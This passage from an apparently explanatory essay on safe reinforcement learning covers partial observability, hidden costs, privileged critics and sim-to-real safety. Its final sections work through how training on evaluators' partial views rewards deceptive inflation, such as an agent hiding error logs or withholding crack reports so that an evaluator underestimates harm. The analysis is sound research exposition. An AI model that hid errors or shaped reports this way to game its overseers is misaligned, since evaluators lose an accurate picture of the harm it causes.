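3. Adjust λ by dual ascent, as in tree search, using the tightened limit and keeping λ below a fixed maximum.

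The theorem bounds the average shortfall in reward over the K rounds and the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. Both bounds include the window error ε(l), the error in the estimates, and an optimisation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. Tightening the limit removes only the window error from the cost bound, so the average cost may still be slightly too high.

How slight the excess is depends on the number of training rounds. For a discount factor of 0.9, four actions, a limit of 0.692 and 10,000 rounds, the full theorem allows the limit to be exceeded by more than 3.5 on average, even with perfect estimates and no window error. Reducing this bound to 0.1 would take roughly 13 million rounds. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that the method converges than that any particular training run was long enough.

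For a fixed window, the number of steps of experience needed for estimation grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/ε, where ε is the error above a floor that more data cannot lower. Halving ε takes about 16 times as much data. The calculation assumes that the policy keeps trying every action often enough, and Zaccaria and colleagues leave open when their algorithm does this.

### What happened in a gridworld

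They tested the algorithm on a grid of 49 cells with a goal and several unsafe cells. The agent never sees its position, only one of five observations (safe, edge, near-hazard, unsafe or goal). A tenth of the time the observation is drawn at random, and movement is also unreliable. The agent earns 1 for every step at the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe cell. The discount factor is 0.9, and the limit on expected total cost is 0.692.

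| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planned with a known model, full observation | 4.162 | 0.692 |
| Planned with a known model, partial observation | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| The same without a limit | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| Learned, current observation only | 1.599 | 1.374 |
| Learned, window of 2 | 2.750 | 1.023 |
| Learned, window of 4 | 3.329 | 0.929 |

The first two rows show that not seeing the state reduces the reward by about 18%. Without full observation, the constrained planner tends to leave dangerous areas by following the edge of the grid instead of taking the central corridor, presumably because the corridor's location is uncertain.

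Memory helped the learner on both measures. But with the longest window, its cost was still 34% above the limit after 10,000 rounds. These runs used exact calculations of each policy's value in the window model, so sampling error did not cause the excess. Replacing those calculations with estimates from simulated experience generally made both reward and cost worse.

The learner in the table used the original limit, not a tightened one, because Zaccaria and colleagues treated κ as unknown. The formula would have been of little use anyway, since with a window of 4, subtracting ε(4) from 0.692 leaves a positive number only if κ is above about 0.76. In a separate test with a window of 3, they lowered the limit by hand in three stages, down to 0.336, and both the true cost and the reward fell. A designer who doesn't know κ can also lower the limit by hand, but has to measure the true cost to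 know when to stop.

### An average over policies

The theorem's guarantee applies only to the average of all K policies, not to any individual policy, including the last. As in tree search, the Lagrange multiplier may never converge, so training can end on a policy that violates the limit.

One remedy is to draw one of the K policies at random before each episode and follow it to the end, as Zaccaria and colleagues do when they evaluate their method. The expected cost is then the average that the theorem bounds, provided the designer keeps all K policies, including cautious ones with low reward.

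The bound also does not make training safe. The first policies act at random with the safety penalty set to zero, and more cautious later policies can offset the harm they do. Zaccaria and colleagues name safe exploration and guarantees for the final policy as the next problems to work on.

### Taking the gauge away

All of this depends on the gauge, because the training procedure reads the actual cost at every step. Other theory, for example *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), avoids this difficulty by defining the reward as a function of the observation and letting the agent see it. That framework does not cover harm that depends on a crack rather than on the alarm.

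Without the gauge, a learner can't find out from experience what the limit applies to. This follows from the definitions here, and a counterpart for rewards has been published. Suppose two worlds have the same states, transitions, observations and rewards, but different cost functions C₁ and C₂. If the learner never receives a cost, everything it does receive has the same probability in both worlds, whatever policy it follows. It therefore ends up with the same policy, or the same distribution over policies, in both. To guarantee the limit in either world, it must choose policies that satisfy the limit in both. If it may fail with probability up to 0.05 in each world, its policy must satisfy both limits with probability at least 0.9.

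More data doesn't help, and neither does cleverer exploration. If 𝒞 is the set of all cost functions that the learner can't tell apart, the strongest limit it can enforce is

max over C in 𝒞 of E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ĉ

For the pipe, repeated inspections would show that pipes come in two kinds, and that one kind, a tenth of the total, sets off the alarm four times as often as the other. Nothing would show which kind leaks. Two worlds therefore fit the observations. In the first, the rarer kind leaks, as in the original example, and in the second, the common kind does. An operator with one inspection per job and a limit of 0.05 on expected cost earns 9.025 if they know the first world is the real one. If they must satisfy the limit in both worlds, their best policy is to take the detour after every clear result and run the pipe after about 28% of alarms, which earns 4.43.

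That policy looks perverse because we know what an alarm means. We know this because someone who understood pipes designed the inspection, not because the operator learned it from experience. A learner without that knowledge has to guard against the possibility that clear results, rather than alarms, indicate danger.

If any cost function is possible, even the detour may be harmful, and the learner can guarantee nothing without at least one policy already known to be safe. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022), the agent starts with such a policy and learns about other actions from labels of "safe" or "unsafe".

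An older, Bayesian approach to constrained learning puts a prior over the possible models, so the unknown cost function becomes part of the hidden state. This gives the operator a definite answer but a weaker guarantee, because the limit applies to the cost averaged over the models. If the two worlds are equally likely, the operator can earn 4.6 under this limit, but any policy that earns this much has an expected cost of at least 0.069 in the second world. The prior never changes, because no observation bears on which world is real.

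Kazemipour and colleagues give the published counterpart for agents that see the state but not always the reward. They call two problems indistinguishable if every sequence of events that the agent could experience has the same probability in both. A problem is solvable if it is indistinguishable only from itself. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) uses the term "hopeless" for the case where the agent never sees rewards. Human feedback can also leave the reward function undetermined. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives an example in which every policy is optimal for some reward function consistent with the feedback of a person who has only a partial view.

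*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) treats reward as part of the observation and finds that models differing only in reward can be told apart exactly when the agent's policy takes the action in the situation where they differ. A learner that observes the cost can therefore distinguish the two worlds, but only by taking the action that may cause harm, just as an operator can learn from experience that running a cracked pipe causes a leak only by running one.

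### Costs that show only some of the time

In practice, usually only some jobs have a gauge. Kazemipour and colleagues describe this partial monitoring with ρ, the smallest non-zero probability that a reward is observed. When ρ is small, the number of steps on which their algorithm may fall noticeably short of the best cautious policy grows in proportion to 1/ρ. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid this factor in the simpler problem of choosing repeatedly among fixed options.

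When the limit is on harm, each of those extra steps may do damage. For example, say one pipe in ten is cracked and the gauge works on one run in twenty. An operator who uses a different pipe each time then needs 200 runs on average to record the first leak, and about 20 pipes have leaked by that point.

In one test, an agent crosses a grid towards a treasure worth 1. Some cells carry a penalty of 10 that the agent never observes. The agent can switch on a monitor that reveals the other rewards, but this reduces its reward by 0.2 per step. Even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time, the algorithm learned to reach the treasure and avoid the cells with hidden penalties, while the best earlier algorithm kept entering them. Telling the agent in advance how the monitor worked cut the number of steps it needed by 30%. The test suits a pessimistic learner because the hidden rewards were the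 worst possible.

A learner can also fail to gather the information it needs. In an example from *Beyond Optimism*, the agent sees what coins are worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that every coin whose value it hasn't seen is worth as much as possible, so it takes the nearest one, which is small, and never presses the button. Rewarding it for getting closer to the large coin doesn't help. In the information avoidance described earlier, a limit gave the agent a reason to stay ignorant, whereas here the agent just has no reason to accept a penalty for information.

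These results depend on two properties of the monitor that safety records often lack. The monitor must be truthful, meaning it returns either the real reward or a blank. A log that records zero when nobody checked isn't truthful, and a learner trained on it will learn the recorded cost rather than the real one. Whether a value is blank must also be unrelated to the value itself, so that the revealed values have the right average. For example, if one job in ten leaks, and a clerk records every leak but only one in nine dry jobs, half the entries will show a leak.

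The agent in this work always sees the state, and no published theorem appears to cover the case where the state is hidden and the agent observes costs only sometimes. The two penalties would probably multiply, since a learner that uses windows would need 1/ρ times as many visits to each window to estimate its cost.

### One verdict for a whole run

Sometimes harm isn't measured at each step, but an evaluator can judge afterwards whether a run was acceptable. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) infers a cost function from an evaluator's feedback, assuming that every state and action is either safe or unsafe and that the learner knows the limit on total cost. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) drop the second assumption, so their learner knows neither the cost nor the limit and receives only a label of "accepted" or "rejected" for a run or its first part. They assume that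 once a run becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable.

It is hard to tell which step made a run unacceptable. A neural network takes the run as input and assigns each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable, and training fits this product to the labels. A step that appears as often in accepted runs as in rejected ones gets a factor close to 1. The negative logarithm of each factor then serves as that step's cost, which any standard method for constrained learning can use.

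The designer chooses the share of runs that must be acceptable, 90% in the main experiments, and the limit on the total of these costs is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. This limit is stricter than necessary. If nine runs in ten have a predicted probability of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.1, the average probability is 0.901, which would meet the 90% requirement, but the average cost is 0.24, more than twice the limit. The protection still depends on how accurate the network's predictions are.

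Low and colleagues' method kept the average true cost below the hidden limit of 25 on all eight simulated robot tasks in their main comparison. On two tasks the averages were close to the limit (22.4 and 24.1, with standard deviations of 5.3 and 3.9), so some training runs probably ended above it. A simpler learner with the same information exceeded the limit on five tasks, and a standard algorithm that saw the true cost at every step exceeded it on three. The method used between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled runs per task. It also earned somewhat less reward, about a fifth less on one task than the algorithm that saw the costs.

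Low and colleagues warn against treating the learned costs as the true hidden costs. Many cost functions would produce the same labels, and the method finds one that is useful for control. This ambiguity is harmless if the designer wants only the limit that the labels reflect, but it could matter if someone reused the learned costs for a different task or with a stricter limit.

The robots in these tasks see their own state, and a program with access to the true cost produced the labels. In a small additional study, a person labelled 100 runs for each repetition of the experiment, judging whether a simulated robot fell over within 150 steps, and the method again produced more acceptable runs than its rivals. It also tolerated a fair amount of noise in the labels. But a labeller's blind spot is different from noise. If the person who labels pipe jobs can't see slow leaks, they will accept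 every job with a slow leak, and the network will fit those labels correctly by treating slow leaks as acceptable.

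## Does training with the true-state cost solve the problem?

In a simulator, an agent can train on the exact true-state cost, which includes harm that gauges and human labellers would miss. Researchers call state information privileged when it is available in training but not to the deployed policy. Training with this information ensures that hidden harm counts against the agent, but doesn't give the deployed agent a new way to detect that harm.

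### A critic that sees more than the agent

Many learning algorithms train two neural networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the total reward or cost that will follow. The critic's estimates show which actions turned out better than expected, and training makes the actor choose those actions more often. With a safety limit, there are usually two critics, one for reward and one for cost. The designer discards the critics after training, so the critics can use information the actor will never have. Algorithms that do this are called asymmetric actor-critic methods.

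The design is common in robotics. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) trains a robot to get up after a fall. The actor receives only what the robot's sensors can measure, such as joint positions and the direction of gravity, while the critic also receives details of the robot's balance from the simulator. *Learning to Recover* (2025) trains a robot with wheels on its legs. Its critic receives collision data that the actor doesn't, which discourages movements that would slam the robot into the ground.

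### Why the critic also needs the history

Giving the critic only the true state is not enough. The state determines how the world responds to the agent's next action, but an agent with memory chooses that action based on its history.

Suppose the pipe operator uses the 80% inspection, runs the pipe after a clear result and takes the detour after an alarm. A cracked pipe then leaks one time in five, because the inspection misses the crack that often. A critic whose only input is the state learns an expected cost of 0.2 for a cracked pipe and zero for a sound one. The table compares its estimates, averaged over the operator's belief, with the true expected cost.

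| Inspection result | True expected cost | Critic with state only | Critic with history and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0 | 0.062 | 0 |
| Clear | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.027 |

The state-only critic estimates the overall average cost correctly, at 0.02, but it assigns most of that cost to alarms, even though this operator never causes a leak after an alarm. After a clear result, its estimate is a fifth of the correct value.

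*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) proves that this bias is a general problem. The argument uses two histories that lead to the same belief but different behaviour. For example, an operator who has not inspected the pipe and one who has had an alarm followed by a clear result both put the chance of a crack at 0.1. If the first runs the pipe and the second takes the detour, their expected costs are 0.1 and 0. A state-only critic, averaged over the same belief, must give both the same estimate, so it is wrong about at least one.

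They also prove that the value of a state is generally not well defined for a policy with memory, because it would have to average over histories of every length and no single probability distribution covers them all. They conclude that a state-only critic can't converge. This conclusion seems too strong for a fixed policy and episodes of limited length, because the average outcome over all visits to a state is then well defined. But that average still mixes histories after which the agent behaves differently, so the bias remains.

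The bias is especially harmful when the agent needs to gather information. A common training method scores each cost-incurring action by its temporal-difference error:

δ = c + γV(next) − V(now)

where c is the immediate cost and V is the critic's estimate of future cost. Inspecting a pipe costs nothing and doesn't change the pipe, so without discounting a state-only critic gives the inspection a score of exactly zero, however many leaks it prevents. *CaPtain* (2026), a method for training robot agents that act by writing code, shows this in practice. Its critic predicts success mainly from the physical state, and requests that only look at or check something get almost no credit. The method also compares the final outcomes of four attempts from the same starting point, which can reward an attempt that succeeded because the agent looked.

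Baisero and Amato's solution is to give the critic both the history h and the state s. Averaged over the belief, its value is exactly the value of the history:

V(h) = Σₛ b(s) V(h, s)

The same holds for the value of each action, so replacing a history-only critic with this one doesn't change the average direction of the actor's training steps. For the pipe, the expected cost after a clear result is 1 if the pipe is cracked and 0 if it is sound. With a belief of 0.027 that the pipe is cracked, these average to 0.027, which is the expected cost given the history alone.

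The comparison of critics covered eight navigation tasks that require memory, with 20 training runs per task. In Heaven-Hell, the agent must choose the correct branch of a fork and can learn which one it is only by visiting a priest first. Only the critic with both inputs produced an agent that solved this task. The state-only critic gave the same estimate whether or not the agent had visited the priest. It was competitive in one of the eight tasks and failed or did worse in the others. Earlier successes with state-only critics are consistent with this result, because those robots worked from images that showed virtually the whole workspace.

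V(h) is already the right value for training the actor, so it is less clear why the state helps at all. Baisero and Amato argue that, in theory, any state drawn at random from the belief would work as well as the true state. They conjecture that the state helps because a neural network has trouble summarising a long history, and a plausible state is a useful hint. If so, a privileged critic speeds up learning, but a history-only critic would learn the same values with enough data.

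### Critics that see part of the state

The full state is rarely available outside a simulator. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) shows that the critic doesn't need it. The paper proves that the critic can use any state-dependent signal i alongside the history h without biasing the actor's training, because averaging Q(h, i, a) over the possible signals gives Q(h, a), the value of action a after history h. The reading from an extra sensor fitted to a pipe during training would qualify, even if it were noisy.

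Ebi and colleagues tested the idea on twelve memory tasks, again with 20 runs each. Critics with selected signals learned faster or more reliably than history-only critics on the navigation tasks, and often matched or beat critics with the full state. There were exceptions, such as the Repeat First task, where the history-only critic did best. On half of the tasks, they report only the best version of the new method, which biases the comparison in its favor.

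More information can also make learning harder if most of it is irrelevant. Ebi and colleagues propose two tests for choosing a privileged signal. One checks before training whether the signal is related to future rewards in a way that the history doesn't explain, and the other checks after training whether the signal improved the critic's predictions. They tried both on an artificial problem where the state has five features, the agent sees two, and two of the other three largely determine the reward. The rewards summed over training came to about 106,000 with no privileged signal, 119,000 with the full state, and 123,000 with the full state minus the irrelevant feature. The last two scores differ by much less than the variation between runs, so they show only that a partial signal can do about as well as the full state.

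None of these experiments had a safety limit. If one did, its designer would have to choose signals for the cost critic separately. In the pipe example, a crack doesn't affect earnings, so a test based on reward would discard the only feature that matters for harm.

### What PIGDreamer adds

*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies privileged information to learning under a cost limit. Its agent steers a simulated robot using a 64 × 64 pixel camera image. The method builds on DreamerV3, which learns a world model (a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action) and trains the actor on sequences the model generates.

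PIGDreamer trains two world models. The first works from camera images and remains in use after training. The second works from privileged information such as the positions of hazards and the robot's velocity. The simulator's extra information enters training in three ways:

- While learning the first world model, the method also builds a summary of the situation from the image and the privileged information together, and trains the image-only summary to resemble it.
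- The networks that predict reward and cost receive privileged information.
- The two critics receive the summaries from both world models, so they have the history as well as information about the state.

To train the actor, the two models run together for 15 imagined steps. The actor chooses each action using the image-based summary, and a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier pushes the expected cost towards the limit.

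Huang and colleagues used two sets of simulated robot tasks, Guard and Safety-Gymnasium. SafeDreamer is a similar method that uses no privileged information. Three other methods use privileged information in different ways. Informed-Dreamer learns to reconstruct it from observations, Scaffolder gives it to the critics and to an extra actor that explores, and Distill trains a student to copy a teacher that receives it. CPO, FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian are standard constrained learners without a world model. The table gives averages over tasks.

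| Benchmark | Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard, 3 tasks | SafeDreamer | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| | Distill | 1.08 | 11.87 |
| | Informed-Dreamer | 3.27 | 4.43 |
| | Scaffolder | 3.38 | 4.67 |
| | PIGDreamer | 10.68 | 4.59 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, 4 tasks | CPO | 11.3 | 28.3 |
| | FOCOPS | 8.9 | 38.8 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 26.6 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 9.9 | 24.9 |
| | PIGDreamer | 14.5 | 6.0 |
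| Safety-Gymnasium, 5 tasks | Distill | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| | PIGDreamer | 12.6 | 1.3 |

The paper's headline improvement of 136% is the gain in reward over SafeDreamer on Guard, where cost rose slightly, from 4.24 to 4.59. Most of the cost comes from a humanoid robot that every method controlled badly. In a task where a four-legged robot avoids hazards, PIGDreamer earned a reward of 14.18, compared with 2.54 for SafeDreamer, at about the same cost. Informed-Dreamer and Scaffolder had almost no cost in that task, but their rewards were below 2.

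The second comparison overstates the difference in safety, because the standard learners had a cost limit of 25 and PIGDreamer had a limit of 2. The standard learners stayed close to their limit, except for FOCOPS on one task, while PIGDreamer's average cost was three times its limit. In the third comparison, PIGDreamer's average cost is below 2, although four of the five tasks are the same. On one of these, a button-pressing task, its cost was 12.5 in the second comparison and 2.01 in the third. It is therefore unclear whether PIGDreamer reliably meets its limit.

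On Safety-Gymnasium, Huang and colleagues also report that LAMBDA, another method based on a world model, earned as much reward as PIGDreamer but exceeded the cost limit. A third such method, Safe-SLAC, failed two tasks and exceeded the limit by a wide margin.

### Do agents without the state underestimate risk?

Huang and colleagues claim that agents without privileged information tend to underestimate future risk. The claim rests on a theorem that compares two optimal values. One is the best that an agent can achieve from a belief b when it sees only observations. The other is

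V_asym(b) = Σₛ b(s) V*(s)

where V*(s) is the best that an agent can achieve from state s if it sees the state at every step from then on. The theorem says that the second value is never lower. For rewards this is true, because free information can't hurt an agent that may ignore it. But the actor in PIGDreamer never sees the state, so the higher value describes a policy that it can't follow.

The paper then derives its claim about risk by applying the same formula, including the maximum over actions, to cost. Suppose exactly one of two pipes is cracked, with equal probability, and the operator has to run one of them. An operator who can't see the crack has an expected cost of 0.5 with either pipe. An operator who can see it has a maximum cost of 1, reached by deliberately choosing the cracked pipe. By the paper's reasoning, the first operator underestimates the risk by half. However, an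 operator who sees the crack and wants to avoid harm has a cost of 0, so replacing the maximum with a minimum reverses the inequality. The theorem compares what different agents could do, and doesn't show that any agent's estimate is wrong.

A critic underestimates a policy's cost when it predicts a lower cost than the policy actually causes. Baisero and Amato's identity rules this out for a fixed policy if the critics are exact. Suppose an operator always runs the pipe. A critic with access to the pipe's true state predicts a cost of 1 if the pipe is cracked and 0 if it isn't, while a history-only critic predicts 0.1. Over many jobs, both predictions average 0.1.

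In practice, critics are approximate, and one that can't see the true state may take longer to learn about a rare harm. It could therefore underestimate the cost, but showing this would require comparing each critic's predictions with the costs that followed, which the paper doesn't do. The Guard results don't suggest underestimation either, because SafeDreamer, which had no privileged information, had a slightly lower average cost than PIGDreamer.

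The theorem also doesn't describe PIGDreamer, the method that Huang and colleagues tested. The theorem's critic takes only the state as input, while PIGDreamer's critics also take a summary of the history, which is the sounder design.

Apart from the theorem, the experiments support the narrower conclusion that privileged information in training can help a camera-guided robot earn more reward without doing much more harm. Most of the gain seems to come from the actor's improved summary of what it sees. When Huang and colleagues removed the step that trains this summary but kept the privileged critics, the method did only slightly better than with no privileged information. In the button task, even an agent that could use the privileged information while acting did no better.

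### What the deployed agent still cannot see

SafeDreamer also learned from the simulator's exact costs, so the comparison with PIGDreamer doesn't show how much those costs matter. A critic that sees only the history can still learn the expected true-state cost if the training costs are exact, as in the finite-window theorem of Zaccaria and colleagues. But even a privileged critic, which sees the full state, will learn the recorded cost if it trains on a faulty log.

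The true-state cost corrects the training signal because it includes harm even when the policy skips inspections. If the log misses half of all leaks, a policy of always running the pipe appears to meet a cost limit of 0.05. In a simulator that counts every leak, the same policy exceeds the limit.

But a privileged critic doesn't expand the set of policies the deployed agent can follow. With the 80% inspection and a limit of 0.05 on average cost, the best policy still runs the pipe after three of every eight alarms, regardless of what information the critic used in training.

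Training a student to copy a privileged teacher can increase harm. A teacher that sees cracks runs every sound pipe, takes the detour around every cracked one and never causes a leak. A student that has only the inspection result sees the teacher run the pipe after 69% of alarms and 97% of clear results. If the student copies those frequencies, it causes harm in about 7.5% of jobs. The student also won't learn to inspect by copying the teacher, which has no reason to inspect. Huang and colleagues blame this information gap for Distill's poor results. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends basing the final evaluation on the student rather than the teacher, and notes that designers can train the student further on the task.

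### From the simulator to the robot

A simulator's costs are exact only for the simulated world. Suppose the simulator assumes that 10% of pipes are cracked, but the true figure is 20%. The policy that just meets the limit of 0.05 in the simulator then causes harm in 10% of real jobs.

The usual precaution is domain randomisation, which trains the agent in many simulators with different physical properties. It doesn't help here if the simulated crack rates are spread evenly from 5% to 15%, because the average harm across simulators is still 0.05.

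As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, found the same weakness on real robots. They trained policies in simulation for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1, then ran five trials with the car and ten with the Go1. Policies trained with domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both robots. They explain the gap with a bound:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) · D

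Here D is the average distance between the next states the simulators predict and the ones that actually occur, and L measures how sharply future cost can change with the state. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the one-step prediction error by 99L, so a simulator that looks accurate over a single step can still be badly wrong about total cost.

D and L are unknown without data from the real robot. SPiDR instead measures how much several simulators' predictions of the next state differ, and adds this difference to the cost with a weight λ. This makes the agent avoid situations where the predictions differ. In the trials, the resulting policies stayed within the limit on both robots, and the Go1 walked about as well as before.

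The proof requires the added penalty to be at least as large as the real gap, but an error shared by all the simulators produces no disagreement between their predictions to penalize. In one test, every training simulator left out the forces on the car's tyres, and SPiDR was still the only method to meet the limit in a more realistic simulator. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show which other omissions the penalty would cover. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large λ and lowering it during trials on the real system, so their "zero-shot" safety depends on the initial λ being large enough.

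When As and colleagues lowered the car's cost limit in simulation to 7.5 and then to zero, its real-world cost fell but stayed too high, partly because the learning algorithm couldn't find a zero-cost policy even in simulation.

In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) counted violations on a Unitree H1 humanoid. The robot's policy was trained to respect joint limits, in episodes that could end early when it broke one, but it still committed 10.04 violations per second on the real robot. They added a filter that adjusts each command as little as possible to keep joint positions, speeds and torques within limits and prevent the robot from hitting itself. With the filter, there were no violations in simulation and 0.80 per second on the real robot. Muraccioli and colleagues attribute the remaining violations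 partly to delays in estimating outside forces when a foot hits the ground.

Evidence from simulation alone can look much better. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports no violations of its hard limits in 5,000 evaluated episodes, so the simulated violation rate is probably below 0.06%. But the humanoid's results show that a simulated rate may be a poor predictor of the real one. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) describes constrained learning on humanoid hardware as an open challenge, although its own method, which limits jerky movement, worked on a real Unitree G1.

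The hardware tests also used limits that the robots could check. For the Go1, As and colleagues chose a limit on joint angles because the robot measures them accurately, and cameras around the track followed the race car's position. In their one test with hidden state, the policy saw only images while the penalty used the true state. The policy met the limit, but the test took place entirely in simulation. To test a real robot's policy against harm it can't detect, a team would have to fit the robot with extra sensors and withhold their readings from the policy. A filter like the humanoid's could not replace such a test, because it can only enforce limits on quantities it can measure or estimate.

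## What happens when harm is judged by a person who sees only part of it?

Many designers have no simulator that can calculate harm, so they ask people to judge it. The evaluator sees a record o⃗ of what the agent did, such as a log or a written answer, and has to guess the rest. Let C(s⃗) be the total true-state cost of a run s⃗, and let B(s⃗ | o⃗) be the probability the evaluator gives to that run after seeing the record. The cost that enters training is then

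C_inf(o⃗) = Σ B(s⃗ | o⃗) C(s⃗)

where the sum covers every run the evaluator considers possible. The formula resembles the belief average C(b, a), but the belief is now the evaluator's, and the agent may know more than the evaluator does.

Suppose the operator inspects the pipe perfectly before each job. The evaluator sees whether the pipe ran and reads any inspection report, but never sees a leak. The operator can withhold a report but can't forge one. If there is no report, the evaluator keeps the prior of a 0.1 chance of a crack.

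| What the operator does | True-state cost | Cost the evaluator infers |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a sound pipe and reports it | 0 | 0 |
| Runs a sound pipe without a report | 0 | 0.1 |
| Runs a cracked pipe and reports it | 1 | 1 |
| Runs a cracked pipe without a report | 1 | 0.1 |
| Takes the detour | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.05 on the average inferred cost, the operator does best to report every sound pipe and run every cracked one without reporting it. The evaluator then infers a cost of 0.1 in one job out of ten and zero in the rest, an average of 0.01. The operator earns 10 per job and causes harm in 10% of jobs, twice the limit, while the evaluator's average is a fifth of the limit.

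The evaluator's prior is correct, and the evaluator would correctly infer an average cost of 0.1 for an operator who never filed a report. The error comes from the operator's choice of which reports to file. Unlike an operator who avoids the inspection, this one knows about the crack.

A separate limit on each job can prevent this. If the evaluator forbids any run with an inferred cost above 0.05, the operator can't run a pipe without a report, and so has to report the sound pipes and take the detour around the cracked ones. At a threshold of 0.1, the operator can again run pipes without a report, and runs every cracked one.

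### What training on partial views rewards

*When Your AIs Deceive You* works out the theory for rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to score well on that model. In the paper's setting, the agent sees the full state, but the human evaluator sees only observations of it.

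Let G(s⃗) be the true total reward of a run, or its return. The evaluator estimates the return of each run by averaging G over the belief B, and prefers record o⃗ to record o⃗′ with probability

σ( β [ E_B(G | o⃗) − E_B(G | o⃗′) ] )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better-looking run. The training algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw everything. If each run always produces the same record, then with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns G_obs(s⃗), the return that the run appears to have. Training therefore maximises

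J_obs(π) = E_π[ G_obs(s⃗) ]

in place of the true expected return J(π).

To describe what goes wrong, the paper splits the evaluator's error in two. The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which a run looks better than it is, and the underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which it looks worse. Averaged over a policy's runs, they satisfy

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

If the policy that training selects looks better than a truly optimal one but is worse, the gap between its apparent and true performance must be larger. By the identity, E⁺ must then be higher, E⁻ lower, or both. The paper's theorem is that at least one of two things must occur: deceptive inflation, where E⁺ rises along with J_obs, or overjustification, where E⁻ falls along with J. An agent that overjustifies sacrifices real performance to give the evaluator a more accurate picture.

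Neither definition refers to intentions. An agent can inflate its performance in this sense without representing the evaluator, because training favours whatever behaviour gets high scores.

### Hiding an error message

In the paper's main example, an agent earns 1 for installing a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also install CUDA with error messages switched off, which keeps any failure out of the log. The evaluator subtracts a further r for a hidden failure. If the log shows only the driver installation, the evaluator suspects with probability q that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it stopped after the driver.

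The paper leaves the numbers open. With r = 5 and an installation that succeeds half the time, they are as follows.

| Policy | True return | Apparent return, q = 0.2 | Apparent return, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors hidden | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −1 | −7 |

When the evaluator is too trusting, training favours a policy that hides errors. The favoured policy changes at q = 5 / (5 + r), which is 0.5 here, and an evaluator more suspicious than that gets the right behaviour.

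However, suspicion can also lead training to select a worse action. If the installation succeeds only 20% of the time, the agent should stop after the driver, for a return of 1. At q = 0.8, stopping still looks like a hidden failure and has an apparent return of −7. Trying the installation with normal logging has a true and apparent return of −1, so training selects it. This is overjustification, because the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it has nothing to hide.

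In simulations of this example, the trained agent changed its behaviour exactly where the formula predicted. The evaluator in those simulations was a program that followed the model's assumptions, so the agreement confirms the calculation but doesn't show that people judge logs this way.

Better instructions to evaluators can't always fix the problem. In another example, no rule for comparing records leads to the best action. Two actions usually look identical, but the better one occasionally leads to a third outcome that looks different. If evaluators prefer the common appearance, training selects the worse action, because it produces that appearance every time. If they prefer the third outcome, training selects for that outcome instead.

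### When the true return can be recovered

The designer might do better by modelling what the evaluator believes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* gives an exact condition for when this can work. Suppose the designer knows B and has unlimited comparisons. The feedback then fits any return function of the form

G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ is a change with two properties. It averages to zero under the evaluator's belief after every possible record, so it never affects a judgement, and it can arise from assigning a reward to each state. If the only such change is zero, the feedback determines the return up to a constant. Otherwise some ambiguity remains, however much feedback the designer collects, as with the indistinguishable cost functions of an unmeasured world.

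In the pipe example, if the evaluator knows only that a pipe ran, any judgement depends on 0.1c₁ + 0.9c₀, where c₁ is the cost of running a cracked pipe and c₀ the cost of running a sound one. The pairs (c₁, c₀) = (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1) give the same total, so the designer can't tell whether the evaluator objects only to leaks or to running any pipe. If some runs come with a report of a crack, the designer can work out c₁ from comparisons of those runs with detours, and then c₀ from the runs without a report.

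This works only if a crack has the same cost whether or not anyone reports it. If hiding a crack can have a cost of its own, the reported runs give no information about the cost of the hidden ones. The CUDA example has this problem because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The feedback is therefore consistent with an enormous reward for succeeding with messages off, and an agent trained on that reward would hide its errors even if the designer had modelled the evaluator perfectly.

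In practice the designer knows the evaluator's beliefs only roughly. The paper proves that small errors in B cause only small errors in the return, provided there is no ambiguity. But how small depends on the problem, and rare harms are an unfavourable case. Suppose the evaluator judges a silent run using a probability of 0.001 that there is a crack, while the designer assumes the evaluator used 0.002. The designer then infers that a leak is half as bad as the evaluator thinks.

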